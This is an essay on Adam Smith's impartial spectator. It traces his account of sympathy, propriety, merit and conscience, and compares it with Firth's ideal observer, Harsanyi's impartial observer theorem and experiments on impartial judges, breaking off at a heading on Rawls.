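# Adam Smith's impartial spectator and the ideal observer

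## How Smith's impartial spectator reaches a judgement

The impartial spectator is the central figure in the moral philosophy of Adam Smith (1723–1790). It is an informed onlooker, real or imagined, who has no stake in the matter and whose sympathy sets the standard for what people ought to feel and do. Smith is better known for *The Wealth of Nations*, but he taught moral philosophy at the University of Glasgow, and his first book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), grew out of his lectures there. The last edition he revised came out in 1790, shortly before his death. Since the 1950s other thinkers have devised their own impartial judges, including the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer and the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer. Some writers now propose giving the role to an AI system.

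Smith wanted to know on what principles "so weak and imperfect a creature as man" does in fact approve of some conduct and condemn other conduct. He set aside how a perfect being would judge. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord points out in *Sentiments and Spectators* that this leaves Smith with an awkward task. People judge by a standard of how things ought to be, so a description of their psychology has to account for the difference between what they happen to approve of and what deserves approval.

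Smith took from his teacher Francis Hutcheson and his friend David Hume the view that morality rests on feeling, and that moral approval is the response of a disinterested onlooker. He rejected Hutcheson's idea of a single inborn "moral sense". Hume held that the onlooker shares the pleasure or pain that an action brings to the people it affects. Smith disagreed, holding that the onlooker shares in the first place the motive of the person who acts.

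### From imagining to approving

Nobody can feel another person's feelings directly. If our brother is on the rack, Smith writes, we cannot sense what he suffers and can only imagine what we would feel in his position. Imagining this produces a fainter version of the feeling in us, which Smith calls sympathy. The word ordinarily meant pity, but Smith deliberately extends it to sharing any feeling, including joy, gratitude and anger, which brings it close to what people now call empathy. As evidence, he observes that people watching a dancer on a slack rope twist and balance their own bodies, and that people who see a blow about to land on someone's leg draw back their own legs.

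Smith thinks that sympathy comes mostly from the situation and much less from the sight of the emotion, though grief and joy do spread a little from one person to the next. A stranger in a rage gets no sympathy from people who do not know what provoked him; they side with whoever he is shouting at. A stranger in tears gets some, but people first ask what has happened, and their sympathy is slight until they know. Sometimes the onlooker has a feeling that the other person lacks. We blush for a man too rude to be embarrassed, and we pity someone who has lost his reason, though he may be laughing and singing.

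The onlooker forms his feeling from the facts of the case, so it can differ from the other person's. If he merely caught the other person's emotion, the two would always match and there would be nothing to judge. An onlooker who has the facts wrong will form the wrong feeling, which is why Smith's spectator has to be well informed.

The onlooker then compares his own imagined response with the response he sees in the other person and notices whether they agree. To approve of someone's feelings as suited to their cause is, in Smith's words, "the same thing as to observe that we entirely sympathize with them". Smith draws a parallel with opinions, where I approve of your conclusion if your arguments convince me, and not otherwise. He thinks we have no further standard to appeal to, since "I judge of your sight by my sight", and of your resentment by my resentment.

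One difficulty is that people often approve of a feeling without feeling much themselves. A man passes in the street in deep distress, and someone explains that he has just heard of his father's death. We think his grief quite right, but we may be busy and barely moved. Smith answers that experience has taught us what such a loss does to people, and that we know we would share the grief if we stopped to picture it. On Sayre-McCord's stricter reading, approval reflects what a person actually feels after imagining himself in the other's place, and a belief about what he would feel is not enough. That reading explains how I can find your mistake understandable without endorsing it, but it fits the example of the grieving man less well. Felt sympathy probably teaches us general rules, which we then rely on when we are distracted.

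### Propriety: an insulted man

Smith uses "propriety" to mean the fit between a feeling and the situation that caused it. Anger is his hardest and most instructive case. Smith gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented to show the steps.

Suppose one guest at a dinner calls another a liar in front of everyone, and the insulted man's anger has a strength of 10. A third guest, who heard the whole exchange and is a friend of neither man, imagines himself in the insulted man's place. His anger is weaker because he is only imagining that he was insulted, and he keeps remembering that he is not really the victim. He can also imagine being the target of the insulted man's anger, and his fear for the man who gave the insult reduces his resentment on behalf of the man who received it. Suppose his anger can reach only 6. As long as the insulted man's anger stays at 10, the onlooker judges that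 anger excessive.

The insulted man wants the company on his side. According to Smith, people crave sympathy for painful feelings far more than for pleasant ones, and resent its absence more. So the man in turn imagines how the scene looks to the onlooker across the table, takes on some of the onlooker's coolness, and becomes less angry. When his anger falls to 6, it matches what the onlooker feels, and the onlooker notices the match and approves. Smith insists that company really does calm people, rather than just making them polite. A room of strangers calms them more than a friend does, because they expect less indulgence from strangers.

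Anger can also be too weak. If the man's anger at the insult is only at 2, the onlooker, whose own anger is still at 6, will think him spiritless. Smith says that even a mob is enraged to see someone submit meekly to ill treatment. Propriety is a middle point that varies from one passion to another. It is low for hunger and bodily pain, because imagining them doesn't change the onlooker's body. Lovers seem faintly ridiculous to everyone else for a related reason, since nobody else's imagination has taken the same turn. People sympathize most easily with great sorrows and small joys.

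The numbers are misleading in two ways. First, the onlooker's feeling need not stay at 6, since Smith observes that a victim's patience often makes other people angrier on his behalf, provided that it does not look like fear. Second, Smith thinks the two feelings never become identical, because knowing that the change of places is imaginary alters the onlooker's feeling in kind as well as in strength. He compares the two feelings to musical notes: "Though they will never be unisons, they may be concords". He thinks social life requires only concord.

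Smith traces humanity and kindness to the onlooker's effort to enter into another person's feelings, and self-command to that person's effort to moderate them. In most cases, merely acting properly is no great achievement. Smith remarks that eating when hungry is perfectly proper, but nobody would call it virtuous.

### Merit: what the insult deserves

So far the onlooker has judged only whether the anger suits the insult. Whether the insult deserves punishment is a question about demerit. An act has demerit when it deserves punishment, and merit when it deserves gratitude and reward. To judge demerit, the onlooker has to consider both parties. He tries to enter into the motive of the man who gave the insult but cannot, and he shares the resentment of the man who received it. Smith calls the sense of demerit a compound of direct antipathy to the motives of the person who acts and indirect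 sympathy with the resentment of the person who suffers.

Both parts are necessary. Suppose the man at dinner really had told a lie that ruined another guest, and the speaker exposed him for that reason. The exposure hurts just as much, but the onlooker now shares the speaker's motive and has no sympathy with the liar's resentment, however fierce. Smith's own example is a murderer on the scaffold who resents his judge. The motive matters for gratitude too. A man who gives away an estate because the recipient shares his name confers a huge benefit but deserves only a small return. Sayre-McCord notices that the two cases are not quite symmetrical, because on Smith's account a foolish motive weakens our sympathy with gratitude, while a proper motive destroys our sympathy with resentment.

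Judgements of merit also do without the comparison that propriety depends on. An onlooker who hears of a great kindness imagines being the person helped, feels grateful, and approves of the helper, whether or not the real beneficiary feels anything. A murder victim can resent nothing, and the onlooker feels the resentment for him. Smith admits that this last sympathy is an illusion, and he still rests on it our immediate sense that the murderer ought to pay. On his account the thought that punishment is useful to society comes later. (He also concedes that luck in how an act turns out sways the spectator.)

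### Hume's objection

Within months of the book's publication, Hume found an apparent contradiction in it. Smith held that approval is always pleasant, that approval rests on sympathy, and that people sympathise with grief. In a letter of 28 July 1759, Hume called the pleasantness of all sympathy the "Hinge of your System" and said it could not be right. He argued that a shared feeling takes its character from the original, so sharing pain must hurt. Otherwise, he wrote, "An Hospital woud be a more entertaining Place than a Ball." D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, the modern editors of Smith's book, quote the letter in their notes.

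Smith replied in a footnote to the second edition of 1761 that an onlooker who approves has the sympathetic feeling, which may be as painful as the grief it copies, and also notices that this feeling matches the other person's. Approval lies in noticing the match, which is always agreeable. In a draft of the note, Smith compared this to two sounds that are each harsh alone but pleasant in harmony.

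Sayre-McCord thinks Smith's reply changes his position, from equating approval with sympathy to equating it with the recognition of sympathy. Raphael and Macfie think it only clarifies his position. The wording favours their reading, because Smith's definition of approval already refers to *observing* that we sympathise, though he had certainly not emphasised the word.

Smith's reply removes the contradiction but deals less well with the hospital example. He had also written that the pleasure of entering fully into a companion's feelings seems to more than make up for the pain of sharing his sorrow. If that were the usual case, visiting the sick would usually be pleasant. His best answer is elsewhere in the book, where he says that sympathy with sorrow falls much further short of the original feeling than sympathy with joy does, so a hospital visitor seldom reaches the agreement that would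 please him.

### How the judgement turns inward

The account so far concerns judging other people, which Smith holds comes first in life and is necessary for judging ourselves. He says that a person who grew up entirely alone could no more think about the beauty or ugliness of his own character than about that of his own face. Society provides the mirror, because we see approval and disgust in the faces of the people we live with. We realise that they are judging us as we judge them, and start to examine our own conduct as it must look to them. Smith writes, "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons", a spectator who judges and an agent whom the spectator judges.

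Smith's friend Sir Gilbert Elliot seems to have objected in 1759 that if conscience begins as a reflection of other people's attitudes, it is hard to see how it could overrule them. Elliot's letter is lost, and Raphael and Macfie infer the objection from Smith's answer, which he included in the 1761 edition. Smith answers that real onlookers are often ignorant of what a person did or why, and some have an interest in the outcome, but I can imagine an onlooker free of both defects and ask what he would feel. Raphael and Macfie remark that neither I nor the real onlookers are better placed to judge in every respect. I know things about my own motives that my neighbours do not, but I also have the strongest reason to judge myself leniently.

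In the third chapter of Part III, Smith explains the correction by comparing it to eyesight. From where he sits writing, a landscape of woods and distant mountains seems no bigger than the small window through which he sees it. He can compare their real sizes only by imagining himself at a spot about equally far from both, and long practice has made this so easy that he hardly notices doing it. Our own interests likewise seem larger to us than other people's. To compare them fairly, we have to look at both from the position of a third person with no particular connection to either side.

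Smith's best-known example, in the same chapter, is an earthquake that swallows up the whole empire of China. A humane man in Europe, with no ties to the place, would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps wonder about the effect on trade, and then go back to his business or his amusements. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would not sleep that night. Yet the idea of sacrificing all those millions of lives to save the finger would horrify him. Smith attributes this horror to conscience, the imagined spectator who reminds us that we are each one of a multitude and no better than anyone else in it. He denies that benevolence explains it, since benevolence is too weak to keep the man awake over the deaths in China.

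The first impression doesn't change in either example. The mountain still looks small and the European still feels only slight grief for China, but the imagined spectator corrects the judgement, and with it the choice. This is a strength because it frees morality from depending on how much we feel for strangers. The comparison with eyesight fails in one respect. We can check our estimate of a mountain by walking over and measuring it, but by Smith's own account we can measure resentment only by what some spectator feels.

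By 1790 Smith had gone further in separating conscience from reputation. He now argued at length that people want both to be praised and to be praiseworthy, meaning fit to be praised even if nobody ever praises them. His evidence is that undeserved praise is unsatisfying. A woman who paints her face should get little satisfaction from compliments on her complexion, and a man applauded for something he never did knows that the applause is for somebody else. Someone who wanted only praise would be content to *appear* fit for society, and would need the desire to deserve praise before he was anxious to really be fit.

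Sayre-McCord traces this further desire to a practical problem. No conduct pleases everyone, so a person who seeks approval has to decide whose approval counts, and eventually discounts anyone who misunderstands the case or stands to gain from it. This is a plausible account of how the distinction arises, and it fits the 1761 text. But in the 1790 text, Smith says that the love of praiseworthiness does not come entirely from the love of praise. We admire certain qualities in others and want to have them ourselves, and to find out whether we do, we have to look at ourselves as impartial spectators would. He even suggests that some of our love of praise comes from the love of praiseworthiness, because other people's good opinion of us confirms our good opinion of ourselves.

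In 1761 Smith wrote that conscience gets its authority largely from the tribunal of public opinion, whose verdicts it often overturns. In the sixth edition, of 1790, he wrote instead that the two tribunals rest on principles "in reality different and distinct", with public opinion based on actual praise and blame, and conscience on praiseworthiness and blameworthiness. Raphael and Macfie attribute the change to a growing distrust of popular opinion. The third, fourth and fifth editions had altered little, but the sixth added a new part on the character of virtue and a new chapter on how admiration for the rich corrupts moral feeling. Smith also added a short paragraph stating that the only precise measure of propriety lies in "the sympathetic feelings of the impartial and well-informed spectator".

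Smith thought that other people's condemnation could shake our conscience. When everyone around us condemns us loudly, he says, the spectator within gives his opinion in our favour "with fear and hesitation". His example is Jean Calas, whom the authorities at Toulouse wrongly convicted of murdering his son and broke on the wheel. With his last breath, Calas seemed to Smith to protest less against the cruelty than against the disgrace. On Smith's account, the less certain we are, the more other people's opinions matter to us. Mathematicians can prove their results, so they hardly care how the public receives them. Poets have no such proof and suffer more from a bad reception, and most people judging their own conduct are more like poets than mathematicians.

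### Two ways of changing places

All of this depends on imagining oneself in another person's position, which Smith describes in two ways. In Part I, the onlooker conceives "what we ourselves should feel in the like situation". I stay who I am and imagine your circumstances happening to me. In Part VII, where he argues against philosophers who trace every feeling to self-love, Smith goes further and has the onlooker imagine being the other person. If I condole with you on the death of your only son, I consider what I would suffer if I were really you, with your character as well as your circumstances, rather than what I would suffer if I kept my own character and profession and lost a son. My grief is therefore entirely on your account and not at all selfish. A man can sympathise in this way with a woman in labour, though he cannot imagine suffering her pains in his own person.

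Part I is inconsistent about whether the onlooker takes on the sufferer's mind. Smith writes that we "become in some measure the same person" as the sufferer, but several of his examples work only if we keep our own minds. We pity a cheerful man who has lost his reason, for example, because we imagine his condition while keeping the sanity he has lost.

The choice matters if the insulted man at dinner is touchy by temperament. An onlooker who keeps his own even temperament reaches 6 and finds the man's 10 excessive. One who takes on the touchiness along with the insult gets close to 10 and approves. If onlookers took on the other person's whole character, their feelings would always match his, and nobody could ever be angrier than he ought to be. The Part VII version is therefore a good reply to the believers in self-love but a poor account of propriety, which requires the onlooker to keep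 some of his own character. Smith gives no rule for how much, and Sayre-McCord likewise leaves open what counts as successfully putting oneself in someone else's place. The natural compromise is to take on the other person's circumstances but keep one's own temperament. This is hard to apply to Smith's bereaved father, whose love for his son is part of both his circumstances and his character.

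## Whether the impartial spectator is an ideal observer

Roderick Firth first described the ideal observer in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). Commentators have often read Smith as an earlier supporter of the same theory, and Sayre-McCord holds Firth largely responsible for that reading. In *Adam Smith and the Modern Science of Ethics* (2012), the economist James Konow reports that most Smith scholars reject this reading.

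### Firth's analysis

Firth asked what people mean when they call an act right or wrong. His answer, quoted in Nir Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, is that calling x right means "Any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way". No such observer has to exist. In *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator* (1986), Gilbert Harman compares such theories with a theory of colour. A red object that looks orange in yellow light is still red because it would look red to normal people in good light. Likewise, an act may seem hateful to biased or ignorant people and still be right.

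On this view the observer's reaction makes the act right, and the philosopher Jason Kawall stresses that the observer does not merely detect a rightness that was already there. Firth called his theory absolutist because the meaning of "right" does not change with the speaker. If "right" meant "I approve of it", two people who disagreed about an act would each be describing their own attitude, and both could be correct. For Firth they disagree about how the same observer would react, so they can't both be correct. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) counts this as an advantage of the theory.

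Firth drew up the observer's properties by looking at how people assess a moral judge, and took each qualification to its limit:

- He knows every non-ethical fact, because people judge badly when they don't know what happened or what will follow. Firth leaves out ethical facts, since an observer who already knew what was right would make the definition circular.
- He can imagine every fact as vividly as if he were perceiving it. Someone may know that a famine killed a million people and still be unable to picture it.
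- He is disinterested, meaning that he has no interest in any particular person or thing as such. He has no child or country of his own to favour.
- He is dispassionate, meaning that he has no emotions directed at particular individuals as such. Jealousy or a personal hatred can distort the judgement even of someone with nothing to gain.
- He is consistent, so he doesn't approve of an act today and condemn the very same act tomorrow.
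- He is "in other respects" a normal person. Without this last property he might have no reaction to anything.

Firth accepted that a plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

Sayre-McCord describes an improved version of Smith's spectator who knows all the facts, cares equally about everyone's welfare and responds in proportion to what people actually feel. He says this spectator corresponds fairly closely to Firth's observer. The two are close in what they know, but Firth does not list equal concern among his observer's traits. He does require disinterestedness, which rules out favourites, but an observer who cared about nobody would also have no favourites. Any goodwill in Firth's observer has to come from his being otherwise normal, and a normal person's goodwill is not obviously equal concern for everyone.

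### The two figures compared

| | Smith's impartial spectator | Firth's ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The situation, motives and feelings of the people involved | Every non-ethical fact |
| Impartiality | No stake in the matter and no special tie to anyone in it | No interests or emotions directed at particular individuals |
| Feeling | Sympathy, usually weaker than the original feeling | Whatever a normal person would feel with the other properties |
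| Origin | Grows out of judging other people and facing their judgement | A definition, drawn from how people assess moral judges |
| What the theory is about | How people judge, and by what standard | What moral words mean |

The impartial spectator and the ideal observer differ most in what they must know. Sayre-McCord points out that Smith never requires his spectator to know an act's long-term effects or the alternatives the person acting overlooked. In the earlier dinner example, the third guest has to know what the insult was and what provoked it, but not how the quarrel will affect the two men's grandchildren.

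Smith also explains more fully why his spectator reacts. Harman raises a version of Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love good actions because they are good, or the actions are good because the gods love them. Anyone who defines rightness by an onlooker's approval must say that acts are right because the onlooker approves. The onlooker then needs some other reason for approving, or he would be approving of his own approval. Smith's spectator has one, because he approves when he can share the feeling behind an act. Firth says only that his observer is otherwise normal, and Harman complains that twentieth-century discussions tended to pass over such psychological questions.

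### Luck, custom and rank

Sayre-McCord's main evidence that the impartial spectator is not an ideal observer is what Smith calls irregularities of sentiment. People are more grateful to someone who helped them than to someone who tried just as hard and failed, and they punish murder more severely than attempted murder. Smith says the impartial spectator feels the same way. Fashion, custom and rank also sway him, as does how easily he can imagine a misfortune. Smith remarks that losing a leg is generally a worse calamity than losing a mistress, but that a tragedy about losing a leg would be ridiculous.

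Smith defends these features, though removing them as defects would produce something like Firth's observer. He argues that judging people partly by results gives them a reason to succeed as well as to mean well, and removes the temptation to pry into everyone's intentions. Respect for rank and custom keeps society orderly and political authority stable. Smith is not entirely comfortable with this, and he calls the influence of fortune a "great disorder in our sentiments" in the same sentence in which he praises its usefulness.

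The irregularities count decisively against treating the impartial spectator as an observer with equal and proportionate concern for everyone. They count less clearly against treating him as an ideal observer by Firth's definition. A person could know every fact, have no favourites and still blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose gun misfired. He could also admire the rich as a class, since that is not an interest in any particular individual, unless the admiration depends on a false belief about them. If these responses are normal, Firth's definition does not exclude them.

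Smith's defence of the spectator also raises a puzzle, because he appeals to the usefulness of the irregularities but denies that usefulness is the basic standard of morality. Sayre-McCord considers whether Smith is only defending useful mistakes, but Smith seems to think the judgements are correct. Another possibility is that Smith justifies the whole practice of moral judgement by the happiness it produces, much as he justifies markets. Sayre-McCord rejects this too, because Smith does not think all happiness is valuable. The pleasure someone takes in wrongdoing, for example, does not justify it. An appeal to happiness therefore needs a prior standard for which happiness is proper, and Smith introduced the spectator to supply that standard.

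Sayre-McCord finds a solution in Smith's argument with Hutcheson, who had said that calling our moral sense good or evil is as absurd as calling the sense of sight black or white. Smith replies that if we saw a man cheering at a barbarous execution ordered by a tyrant, we would call his approval itself vicious. People can therefore judge moral standards morally, but only by the standards they already have. When Smith says that the influence of luck is useful, he appeals to a consideration that already carries weight with the impartial spectator, within the limits of propriety and merit. Judging standards this way is a real test, since a standard may condemn itself, but Sayre-McCord doesn't claim that passing it proves a standard true.

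Ben-Moshe doubts that the test is real. If the impartial spectator examines his own approvals, he will share them and so approve of them. If a different spectator does, it is unclear why that spectator is not the true standard. Sayre-McCord later suggested asking whether the impartial spectator would approve of *our using him* as the standard, and Ben-Moshe replies that the spectator has no conceivable reason to refuse. But Smith's chapter on how admiring the rich corrupts moral feeling describes a way of judging that a spectator might well want people to give up.

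Ben-Moshe would rather have actual people test the spectator, by asking whether they can recognise it as a better version of themselves. They can recognise Smith's spectator in this way but, he argues, not Firth's ideal observer. This is a good reason to think that Smith's standard is usable, but a weaker reason to think it correct, since a bigot may also recognise a more consistent bigot as a better version of himself.

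### An ordinary onlooker

The political theorist Michael Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, thinks that modern readers have made Smith's spectator far too imaginary. He quotes the Smith scholar T. D. Campbell, for whom the spectator is usually just "the ordinary person when he is in the position of observing" people with whom he has no special connection. Anyone who watches two strangers argue over a parking space is in that position, and deserves no credit for it. (Konow, oddly, lists Campbell among the few who read Smith as an ideal observer theorist.)

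Frazer calls this natural impartiality, which a person has when he has no reason to favour one side. A person who does have such a reason, and tries to judge as if he did not, needs artificial impartiality. Firth's observer and the imagined spectator of conscience are both devices for achieving the artificial kind, but Frazer holds that Smith uses the imagined spectator only for the harder cases, when we judge ourselves, our friends or our families.

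Konow says the impartial spectator is not a real person, and notes that Smith uses the phrase "real spectator" only three times. That description fits Part III, where the judge of one's own conduct is imagined. In the early parts of the book, the onlooker who judges other people's anger is generally an actual person, and neither spectator is omniscient.

The distinction matters in practice because people can consult a natural spectator and make him more impartial, for example by having musicians audition behind a curtain or by hiding an author's name from a journal's reviewers. Frazer finds it hard to see how anyone could begin to work out what Firth's observer would approve of, since no such observer exists to ask. He thinks that people with a stake would judge more fairly if they could learn what an uninvolved person thought. His indirect evidence is a speed-dating experiment by Daniel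 Gilbert and colleagues, in which students predicted their enjoyment of a date more accurately from an acquaintance's reaction to the same partner than from a detailed profile. Frazer knew of no study that had tested the idea on impartial judgement.

Being uninvolved is not enough to make someone impartial. Parents who watch their children fight have nothing to gain themselves but still take sides. People in a dispute also have a strong incentive to present an ally as neutral.

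### Whether the spectator shares his society's prejudices

An onlooker with no ties to either side may still share the prejudices of everyone around him. Harman shows that this is hard to avoid on Smith's account. The spectator asks how he would react in the other person's place. If he were in that place, he would adjust his reaction to what other onlookers could sympathise with, and his best evidence of what they could sympathise with is how people usually behave. Convention therefore affects what he imagines feeling, and so what he approves of.

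Smith accepts some of this. He observes that manners admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and that the same spending would seem miserly in a Polish nobleman but extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. He adds that a nation's manners generally suit its situation.

Ben-Moshe tries to keep this flexibility without making every custom right. He distinguishes a societal spectator, who applies his own society's standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts, from a universal one, who can judge the standards themselves. Both must take everyone concerned into account, but among slaveholders "everyone" may in practice mean other slaveholders. The universal spectator removes that restriction. This spectator forbids practices such as slavery and genocide but leaves most local virtues alone. Ben-Moshe calls his theory a "modest" ideal observer theory. He uses it to explain what makes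 moral judgements correct, whereas Firth mainly used ideal observer theory to define moral words.

Ben-Moshe's best textual evidence is a passage in which Smith calls the judge within us "a man in general" and "the representative of mankind". Smith added it in the second edition and replaced it with a slightly different one in the sixth.

Ben-Moshe also explains how a slaveholder could get from one spectator to the other. He learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines himself in their situation. His conscience begins to take account of their interests, which makes it easier for him to imagine being one of them, with their character as well as their circumstances. Eventually he sees their interests as equal to his own. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton used what he had learned from living among Africans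 to deny that they commonly sold their own children. He also asked readers to picture the terror of women whom sailors brought naked on board.

Ben-Moshe concedes that Newton's case does not demonstrate the whole process. Newton had given up slave voyages more than thirty years before he wrote the essay, so knowledge and close contact had not been enough at the time. The account shows that a person can escape his society's prejudices by Smith's methods, but not that he will.

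Infanticide is a harder test, because Smith discusses it himself. He says that long custom in ancient Greece had authorised killing infants for reasons of convenience that "could by no means excuse it". He is more lenient towards the poorest societies, where a parent may be unable to feed both himself and the child. As Ben-Moshe says, Smith was clearly willing to call a whole society wrong. But Smith also reports that Plato and Aristotle accepted the practice. They were well informed and reflective and had no stake in the matter, but this did not lead them to reject it. Sympathy with the infant might have, but they had learned from custom not to extend it.

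The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone should idealise the onlooker. We trust a watch more when it is in good condition because it is then more likely to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. Someone who thinks that the onlooker's reactions *create* the moral facts cannot give this reason. Ben-Moshe answers that people already treat each other's approval as the measure of conduct, and that the impartial spectator only corrects the ignorance and self-interest of real onlookers. This justifies Smith's modest improvements fairly well. But ordinary complaints about biased or ignorant judges do not obviously call for the omniscience of Firth's observer, though Firth could say that he corrected the same faults and merely went further.

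### Why an agent should care

Even a perfectly fair spectator might seem irrelevant to the person who has to act. Harman once objected that these theories make morality "outer directed", as though a good person keeps a promise in order to please an audience. Nick Zangwill similarly argues that we sometimes do what is right because it is right, without thinking of anyone's approval.

Ben-Moshe replies with Smith's distinction between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it, and adds a story about how the second desire develops. A mother praises a child for a drawing that his brother made. The child may enjoy this at first, but later wants praise only for his own work. Then he notices that his mother would praise anything he drew, and wants the opinion of someone with no reason to flatter him. Eventually he can be satisfied knowing that an impartial spectator would approve, even if nobody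 does.

This does not quite meet Zangwill's objection, since the child still wants approval, though of a better kind. Harman sees that if what "ought to be approved of" just means what impartial spectators would approve of, then wanting to deserve approval is still wanting to be someone they would approve of. He finds a better answer in Smith's account of conscience. A child who regularly looks at himself as others see him comes to approve and disapprove from that position on his own behalf. He comes to dislike cheating, and when he refuses to cheat he acts on that dislike, with no audience in mind. Harman concludes that the moral agent "has in part become an impartial spectator". This answer works only if a person can become the spectator, which nobody could do if the spectator had to be omniscient. Harman still does not settle for Smith's theory, and leaves open whether a theory that starts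 from the agent's own reasons would be better.

### Experiments with real spectators

The economists Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, tested several kinds of impartial judge on 192 students in Germany. In each group, three people received starting sums that averaged 40 units of experimental money and ranged from 40 each to 0, 20 and 100. These three and a fourth person, who was not a recipient, each proposed how to divide another 180 units among the three recipients. It was always possible to propose a division that left all three with 100. The computer carried out one of the four proposals at random, and the process ran for 12 rounds.

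The three recipients did not know which starting sum was theirs. Aguiar and colleagues called them veiled stakeholders, after John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. The fourth person received a fixed 60 units for deciding, so the division could not affect his pay. Some of these deciders also received a low, medium or high starting sum and knew which it was, and the experimenters called them impartial spectators. They called the other deciders, who always started with 40, ideal observers.

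The outsiders with a fixed sum chose complete equality in 68% of their decisions, compared with 57% for the veiled stakeholders and 54% for the outsiders with a position. Willingness to take risks explained some of the stakeholders' choices, since those who liked risk gave more to the high position, perhaps hoping that it was theirs. It could not explain the choices of the outsiders with a position, whose own payoffs were not at stake. When these outsiders departed from equality, they favoured recipients in the same position as themselves. Those in the low position gave low recipients about 20 units more than the outsiders with a fixed sum did. The difference was about 18 units for the medium position and 7 for the high one. The statistical evidence was reasonably strong only for the low position.

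This looks like a defeat for Smith because the labels are misleading. The "ideal observers" were students with no special knowledge, much closer to Frazer's ordinary onlooker than to Firth's definition. The "impartial spectators" had something in common with one of the parties, whereas Smith requires a judge with "no particular connexion" to either side. When Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) published the study in a journal, they renamed the two groups "detached observers" and "involved spectators". Even an arbitrary similarity was enough to bias people, which supports Smith's requirement. Konow cites another experiment, by Chavanne, McCabe and Paganelli, in which sharing an experience with one recipient made no difference, so the effect may not be robust.

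Konow draws a more favourable conclusion from the wider research on uninvolved judges. In his 2000 experiment, people who divided money between themselves and a stranger took more than uninvolved people gave to someone in the same position. In other studies, uninvolved people agreed with each other more than people with a stake did, and when two parties had opposing interests, the average uninvolved judgement fell between theirs. In *The Moral High Ground* (2008), Konow found that relevant information made the bias of people with a stake insignificant, while irrelevant information only reduced it.

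Konow concludes that a real onlooker guides moral judgement better than the spectator a person imagines when judging himself, because self-deception can distort the imagined one. Many real onlookers are better still, since their individual errors tend to cancel out, though any prejudices they all share will remain however large the group. Konow and two colleagues found that uninvolved people in the United States and Japan had the same preferences about fairness, which suggests that some of these judgements are more than local custom. But that study concerned only people whom everyone already agreed were owed fair treatment, and a slaveholding society is wrong about who is owed it.

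## Harsanyi's impartial observer and Binmore's empathetic preferences

Neither Smith nor Firth gives a rule for judging a policy that helps some people and hurts others. John Harsanyi proposed an exact one in the 1950s. His impartial observer ranks societies as if he were equally likely to be any of their members, and prefers the one with the highest average utility. The economist Ken Binmore later tried to explain why people find this kind of reasoning fair, without assuming they have a duty to be fair.

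### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose someone has to choose between two ways of organising a society. Harsanyi asks which he would choose if he were equally likely to turn out to be any member of the society. He would take on that person's tastes as well as their income and position, so he would judge a monk's life as the monk does. William Vickrey had published a similar idea in 1945, and later compared his judge to a would-be immigrant who does not know what he will earn in each country. But Vickrey's judge kept his own tastes, whereas Harsanyi's gives them up, rather as Smith's spectator does in Part VII.

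Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, separates the argument into four steps:

1. To the observer, society x is a lottery with n equally likely prizes. Prize i is being person i in society x, with person i's tastes.
2. The observer's choices between lotteries are consistent in the sense defined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theorem then assigns each prize a number, its utility, so that he always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Since each prize has a chance of 1/n, the expected utility of x is the sum of the n utilities divided by n.
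3. When the observer compares being person i in x with being person i in y, he accepts person i's own preference. The utility he gives to being person i in x can therefore serve as person i's own utility, u_i(x).
4. Every observer ranks the prizes in the same way, so they all arrive at one formula:

W(x) = (1/n) Σ u_i(x)

If three people have utilities of 10, 4 and 4 in society x, and 5 each in society y, the average is 6 in x and 5 in y. So the observer chooses x, although two of the three would be better off in y.

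Harsanyi himself saw a connection with Smith. In his 1977 book he described the moral point of view as that of "a sympathetic but impartial observer", and Mongin notes that Smith is the only person he refers to there. (In a 1958 paper he had also endorsed a version of Kant's rule that moral principles must apply to everyone.)

Unlike Smith's spectator, Harsanyi's observer judges outcomes only by people's utilities. If two insults leave everyone with the same utilities, he ranks them equally, even if one speaker was exposing a dangerous liar and the other enjoyed humiliating people. He could include motives in his description of each society, but they would count only as far as someone in it cared about them. Smith's spectator considers the speaker's motive when deciding whether the insulted man's resentment deserves any sympathy at all.

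Smith's spectator and Harsanyi's observer are also impartial for opposite reasons. The spectator knows who everyone is but has nothing to gain. The observer has a great deal to gain, because he is about to become one of the people concerned. He is fair only because he does not know which one, so he needs no goodwill towards anybody. In the experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, the students in roughly the observer's position chose equality less often than the outsiders who received a fixed payment.

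### Whether every observer would agree

Mongin shows that the first three steps are not enough, though Harsanyi's presentation can suggest otherwise, and that the fourth is hard to defend. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine about a rich, anxious banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker. Even if each man understands perfectly what the other's life is like, tastes included, the banker may prefer to be the shoemaker and the shoemaker to be the banker. Neither has made a mistake, but they rank the same two prizes in opposite orders. Without step 4, each observer has his own table of utilities and his own average, so two impartial observers can disagree about which society is better.

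Harsanyi defended his view by arguing that tastes have causes, so an observer who knew the laws of psychology could work out how satisfied anyone would be in any situation, and all such observers would reach the same answer. Mongin grants them this extraordinary knowledge but still denies that their preferences must agree. This seems right, since the banker and the shoemaker already know all the facts, and learning more could not settle their disagreement.

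The first step is also open to doubt, because having no idea who you will be is not obviously the same as having an equal chance of being each person. An observer who used his own estimates of the chances would give people unequal weights. Doubling all of one person's utilities also changes the weights, since the new numbers describe his preferences just as well but give him twice the influence on the average. Mongin concludes that the theorem is not enough to derive utilitarianism from impartiality.

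### Rawls's charge

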